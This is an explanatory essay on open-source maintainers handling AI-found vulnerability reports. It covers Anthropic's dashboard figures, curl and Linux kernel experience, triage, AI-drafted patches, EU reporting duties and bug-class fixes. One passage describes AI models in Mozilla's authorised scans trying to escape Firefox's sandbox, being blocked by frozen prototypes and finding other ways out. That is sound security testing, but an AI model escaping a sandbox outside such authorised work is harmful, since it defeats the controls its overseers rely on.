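Anthropic's disclosure dashboard is the best public evidence on how well open-source projects keep up with vulnerability reports. It counts the vulnerabilities that Claude models found and that Anthropic or its partners reported to maintainers. The figures for 22 May come from a mailing-list message that quoted the dashboard's first version, and those for 2 November come from its update.

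| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received them | 281 | 680 |
| Findings patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day deadline. Some projects fix bugs without an advisory, so Anthropic may not notice the fixes. Maintainers also had too much to do already. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

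By November, the 90-day period no longer explained much of the backlog from May, because all 1,596 findings in the first count were more than five months old. Even if each of the 629 patches had fixed one of them, about 60% of those findings would still have had no known patch.

Some of the 60% that weren't fixed were duplicates, and maintainers may have decided not to fix others because they fell outside the project's threat model. Of the 5,087 findings in the November count, 3,225 went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, so some may be false. The dashboard doesn't show how many hours each fix took, and its overall figures don't separate small projects from large ones. Users may not have installed a patch even if it is in the project's code.

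The dashboard's total fell between October and November. Anthropic explains that many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of its other findings, so it stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn. Removing them raises the share patched without anyone fixing more bugs, so part of the rise from 6% to 12% may come from the change in counting. The duplicates also mean that maintainers had received many reports about bugs Anthropic had already found.

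More reports are on the way. By 2 November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through that route. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report others.

Companies have moved faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta, its customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to rely on volunteers or go through a disclosure process. Curl, which has paid developers, had also dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in its November report by the time Stenberg wrote about it that month.

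### Six hours a week

Suppose two maintainers have six hours a week between them, and each fix takes four hours, from reading the report to publishing the advisory. They can fix 1.5 bugs a week. A researcher sends them 30 real vulnerabilities and will publish the details after 90 days. Fixing them all would take 20 weeks, but 90 days is just under 13. By the deadline, they will have fixed 19 and left 11 open.

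The result changes a lot if other reports arrive or if an AI model helps with the patches. This table assumes that maintainers deal with new reports first and that AI drafts cut the time for each fix to two hours.

| Situation | Old bugs fixed per week | Weeks to fix all 30 | Open after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else arrives | 1.5 | 20 | 11 |
| One new vulnerability a week | 0.5 | 60 | 24 |
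| AI drafts, nothing else arrives | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| AI drafts, one new vulnerability a week | 2 | 15 | 5 |

If the maintainers find the 30 bugs themselves, the work still takes 20 weeks, but nobody will publish the details on day 90. They can fix the worst bugs first and put off the next scan. They can also avoid having 30 open bugs at once by scanning a few files, stopping when they have five bugs, and fixing those in a little over three weeks.

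The drawback of working in small batches is that the worst bug may be in a file the maintainers haven't reached yet. Starting with the files that handle data from untrusted sources reduces this risk. Someone else may also find one of the bugs in the meantime and exploit it, or report it with a deadline, so the maintainers' time is limited even though they set their own pace.

### From false reports to too many real ones

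Maintainers have much less control over what strangers send them. Curl began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019, and in the early years more than 15% of the reports were confirmed vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed AI slop, a decline in the quality of reports written by people, and reporters who cared more about finding faults than about improving curl. Curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. It was an extreme case, though. Figures from HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, showed no similar rise in bad reports at comparable projects such as Ruby and Node.

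*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the reports curl received became better and more numerous from March. By May, more than one was arriving each day, about twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

Curl's maintainers then took all of July off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers recovered and had time for other work again. Several other projects took breaks too. Stenberg knew of no harm to users but admitted it was too early to tell whether attackers had gained anything.

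Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. He accepts that attackers will also see the flaws earlier, which is why serious ones remain private. A small project could split its reports the same way, provided people who can help are watching its public tracker.

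The Linux kernel went through a similar change. Willy Tarreau, one of its maintainers, said reports to its security list rose from two or three a week to about ten a week, and then to five to ten a day by early 2026. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying most reports were now correct, the team had to bring in more maintainers, and two people often reported the same bug. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, concluded that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost unmanageable*.

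Under the Linux kernel's new rules, fixes for bugs found with AI go through the public patch process, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*. The test case goes to the maintainers privately, and exploit details stay out of the patch description. If the test case doesn't work, or the AI tool can't produce one, the rules call for seriously questioning the report.

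Small projects have published much less about their experience. Anthropic's dashboard includes a high-severity flaw in libass, a library that draws video subtitles, so small libraries get these reports too. The dashboard doesn't show how much time the maintainers spent on the report or what other work they had to put off. The experience of curl and Linux is a useful warning, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many reports a little-known library should expect.

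The number of bug reports may fall. Tarreau suspected in March that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, which would mean that the kernel's backlog of old bugs was shrinking. rgmoore (2026) replied in *Significant raise of reports* that the backlog will shrink only if projects check new code just as carefully before accepting it. In November Torvalds thought the worst might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). But in October Stenberg expected no decline at curl for several months.

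### Which bugs to fix first

The Apache Software Foundation, whose scan reports put the bugs that matter most in real use first, lets each project decide what a finding means for its code and fix it on its own schedule. The image library's maintainers could use the same order for these four invented findings:

| Finding | Scanner's rating | Who can trigger it | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small picture takes 30 seconds to open | Medium | Anyone who can send a picture to a user of the chat program | Second |
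| A picture makes the library write outside its memory | High | The same people | First |
| The same kind of error, but only with an option that no known program turns on | High | Nobody, as far as the maintainers know | Third |
| The library crashes if a program passes a negative size | High | Only the program's own developers | Treat as an ordinary bug |

The medium-severity bug comes before one of the high-severity ones because strangers can already exploit it. The maintainers should still fix the third bug, since a program might turn on the option that exposes it next year.

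The order of fixes matters most when the list is long. If strangers can reach six of the 30 bugs, maintainers who fix those first will finish them in four weeks. Fixing the bugs in random order would, on average, leave the last of the six until about week 18.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports Kubernetes and other open-source projects, suggests that maintainers do a quick first sort by giving an AI model the threat model and a report, then asking which parts of the threat model the flaw breaks, if any. This takes a minute, but a maintainer should check the answer before closing a report, because an error could lead them to dismiss a serious flaw.

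### Patches written by AI

AI models can write patches too, but the evidence on the quality of those patches is mixed. Curl's maintainers had to write most of the fixes for their November report themselves. Apache's scans with Mythos 5 came with separately reviewed patches, but the foundation hasn't said how many its projects accepted.

The Linux kernel's experience with AI-assisted patches has been mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that poor AI patches took up too much of the reviewer's time. But Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) describes many AI-assisted fixes in a November test version of the kernel, which Torvalds found encouraging. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that in the latest kernel version, AI-written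 fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs safely.

These reports are compatible, because a draft helps only if checking it is much quicker than writing the patch. Suppose a maintainer can write a patch in two hours. If checking a draft takes half an hour, drafts save time if more than a quarter of them are good enough to use. If checking takes an hour and a half, more than three quarters must be usable. A draft of a short patch to familiar code may easily save time, but a long patch from a stranger often won't.

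CNCF thinks maintainers are likely to get better patches from a model than outsiders, because they know the code and can direct the model. They can ask for the smallest change that removes the flaw's cause, plus a test that fails before the change and passes after it. A second agent can then try to break the patched version. In the image library, this agent might find the very wide picture that gets past the second version of the check. Whoever submits the patch is still responsible for it, so a maintainer who can't explain why it works shouldn't merge it.

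### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers, which are mainly companies that sell software or devices containing it, to report vulnerabilities.

The Act also covers "open-source stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. According to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), they must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, keep a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules. Stewards are exempt from penalties.

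Volunteers who publish a library in their own names, without an organisation behind them, generally aren't stewards. But a maintainer who sells the software could count as a manufacturer and should get legal advice.

Finding a vulnerability in a scan doesn't by itself trigger the duty to report active exploitation, so the Act gives maintainers little reason to avoid scanning. It could still create work for volunteers indirectly, because a company responsible for a product will probably ask the maintainers of the libraries inside it which versions have a flaw and when a fix will come. Maintainers can answer most of these questions for everyone at once by publishing a clear advisory.

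### Removing a whole class of bugs

Sometimes one change removes the need for many separate fixes, as when Mozilla froze Firefox's prototypes. In JavaScript, if an object lacks a property, the program looks for it in the object's prototype. Suppose privileged code checks whether a request has a property called "allowed". An attacker who can add "allowed" to the prototype can make every request seem to have permission.

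Nobody can add anything to a frozen prototype, so the AI models that tried this route in Mozilla's scans failed. This is good evidence for the change, because the models were trying to escape the sandbox and had the source code. However, Mozilla doesn't say how many times they tried, and they found other ways out. A general defence can also have its own flaws. One of the twelve bugs Mozilla published was in the checks around RLBox, which isolates outside libraries within Firefox.

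Curl is making a similar change to its handling of memory. The high-severity flaw it fixed in October was a use-after-free. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found it with OSS Scanner. When a server interrupted an upload in a particular way, curl kept a pointer to the finished transfer's memory. A malicious server could then put its own data there and, under rare conditions, run code on the user's computer. Curl has been replacing such pointers with identifiers that it looks up each time. If the transfer no longer exists, the lookup should find nothing. Stenberg says this is slightly slower but safer when programmers make mistakes.

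A memory-safe language would prevent such errors more broadly, but rewriting a whole project is rarely realistic for volunteers. A rewrite would also leave many flaws in place. Stenberg estimates that a language such as Rust would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026. One AI-assisted Rust version of curl reportedly cost $8,600. While agents spent about three weeks writing it, the original project fixed about 200 bugs that the new version still had. A small image parser is easier to replace than all of curl, and memory errors may make up a larger share of the parser's flaws.

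Small projects have cheaper options too:

| Problem | One change that covers many cases | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes that wrap around | Use one safe function for every size calculation | Editing each place that calculates a size |
| Pictures that use too much memory | Check the limit before any decoder starts | Programs need a way to allow very large pictures |
| Bugs in a format that hardly anyone uses | Delete support for the format | A few users lose a feature |
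| Database commands hidden in user input | Pass user input to the database separately from the command | Rewriting old queries |

Curl also plans to remove several features, including NTLM (an old login method) and SMB (a file-sharing protocol). Future scans then won't have to cover that code.

If eight of the 30 bugs come from size calculations that wrap around, fixing them separately takes 32 hours. Writing one safe function, using it everywhere and testing it might take 12. The 20 hours saved would be more than three weeks' work for the two maintainers. A simple automated check can then stop anyone from adding another unsafe calculation.

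### Does more scanning overload volunteers?

Advising everyone to scan could leave maintainers even shorter of time. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that finding and disclosing flaws probably won't secure open source if the people doing it ignore whether projects can respond. It wants AI companies to show restraint and give maintainers more support. It welcomes $12.5 million in grants from AI and technology companies, made in March to help maintainers handle reports.

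The Council also points out that attackers don't always need a flaw in the code. In the Shai-Hulud and Miasma attacks, malicious packages spread through the accounts and systems that projects use to publish updates. Two maintainers with six hours a week might protect their users more by spending the first hour securing those accounts than by running another scan.

CNCF tells projects that want to wait for the next model that attackers aren't waiting. The kernel's experience supports this, since its security team says different researchers often find the same bug on the same day. If a project doesn't look for its own bugs, a stranger may soon report them or an attacker may exploit them.

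This argument is weaker for a little-known library than for Linux, which thousands of people examine. Perhaps nobody else would look at the library for years. But its maintainers can't know that, and as scans get cheaper, strangers have less reason to skip small projects.

The objection applies most strongly to people who scan other projects' code and send the results to somebody else. CNCF tells them not to automate their reports, and to check that each test attacks the real program rather than a copy of part of its code. Maintainers who scan a library they depend on should follow the same rules. When they scan their own code, they can stop once they have enough to fix. If serious reports are already waiting, they should fix those before scanning for more.
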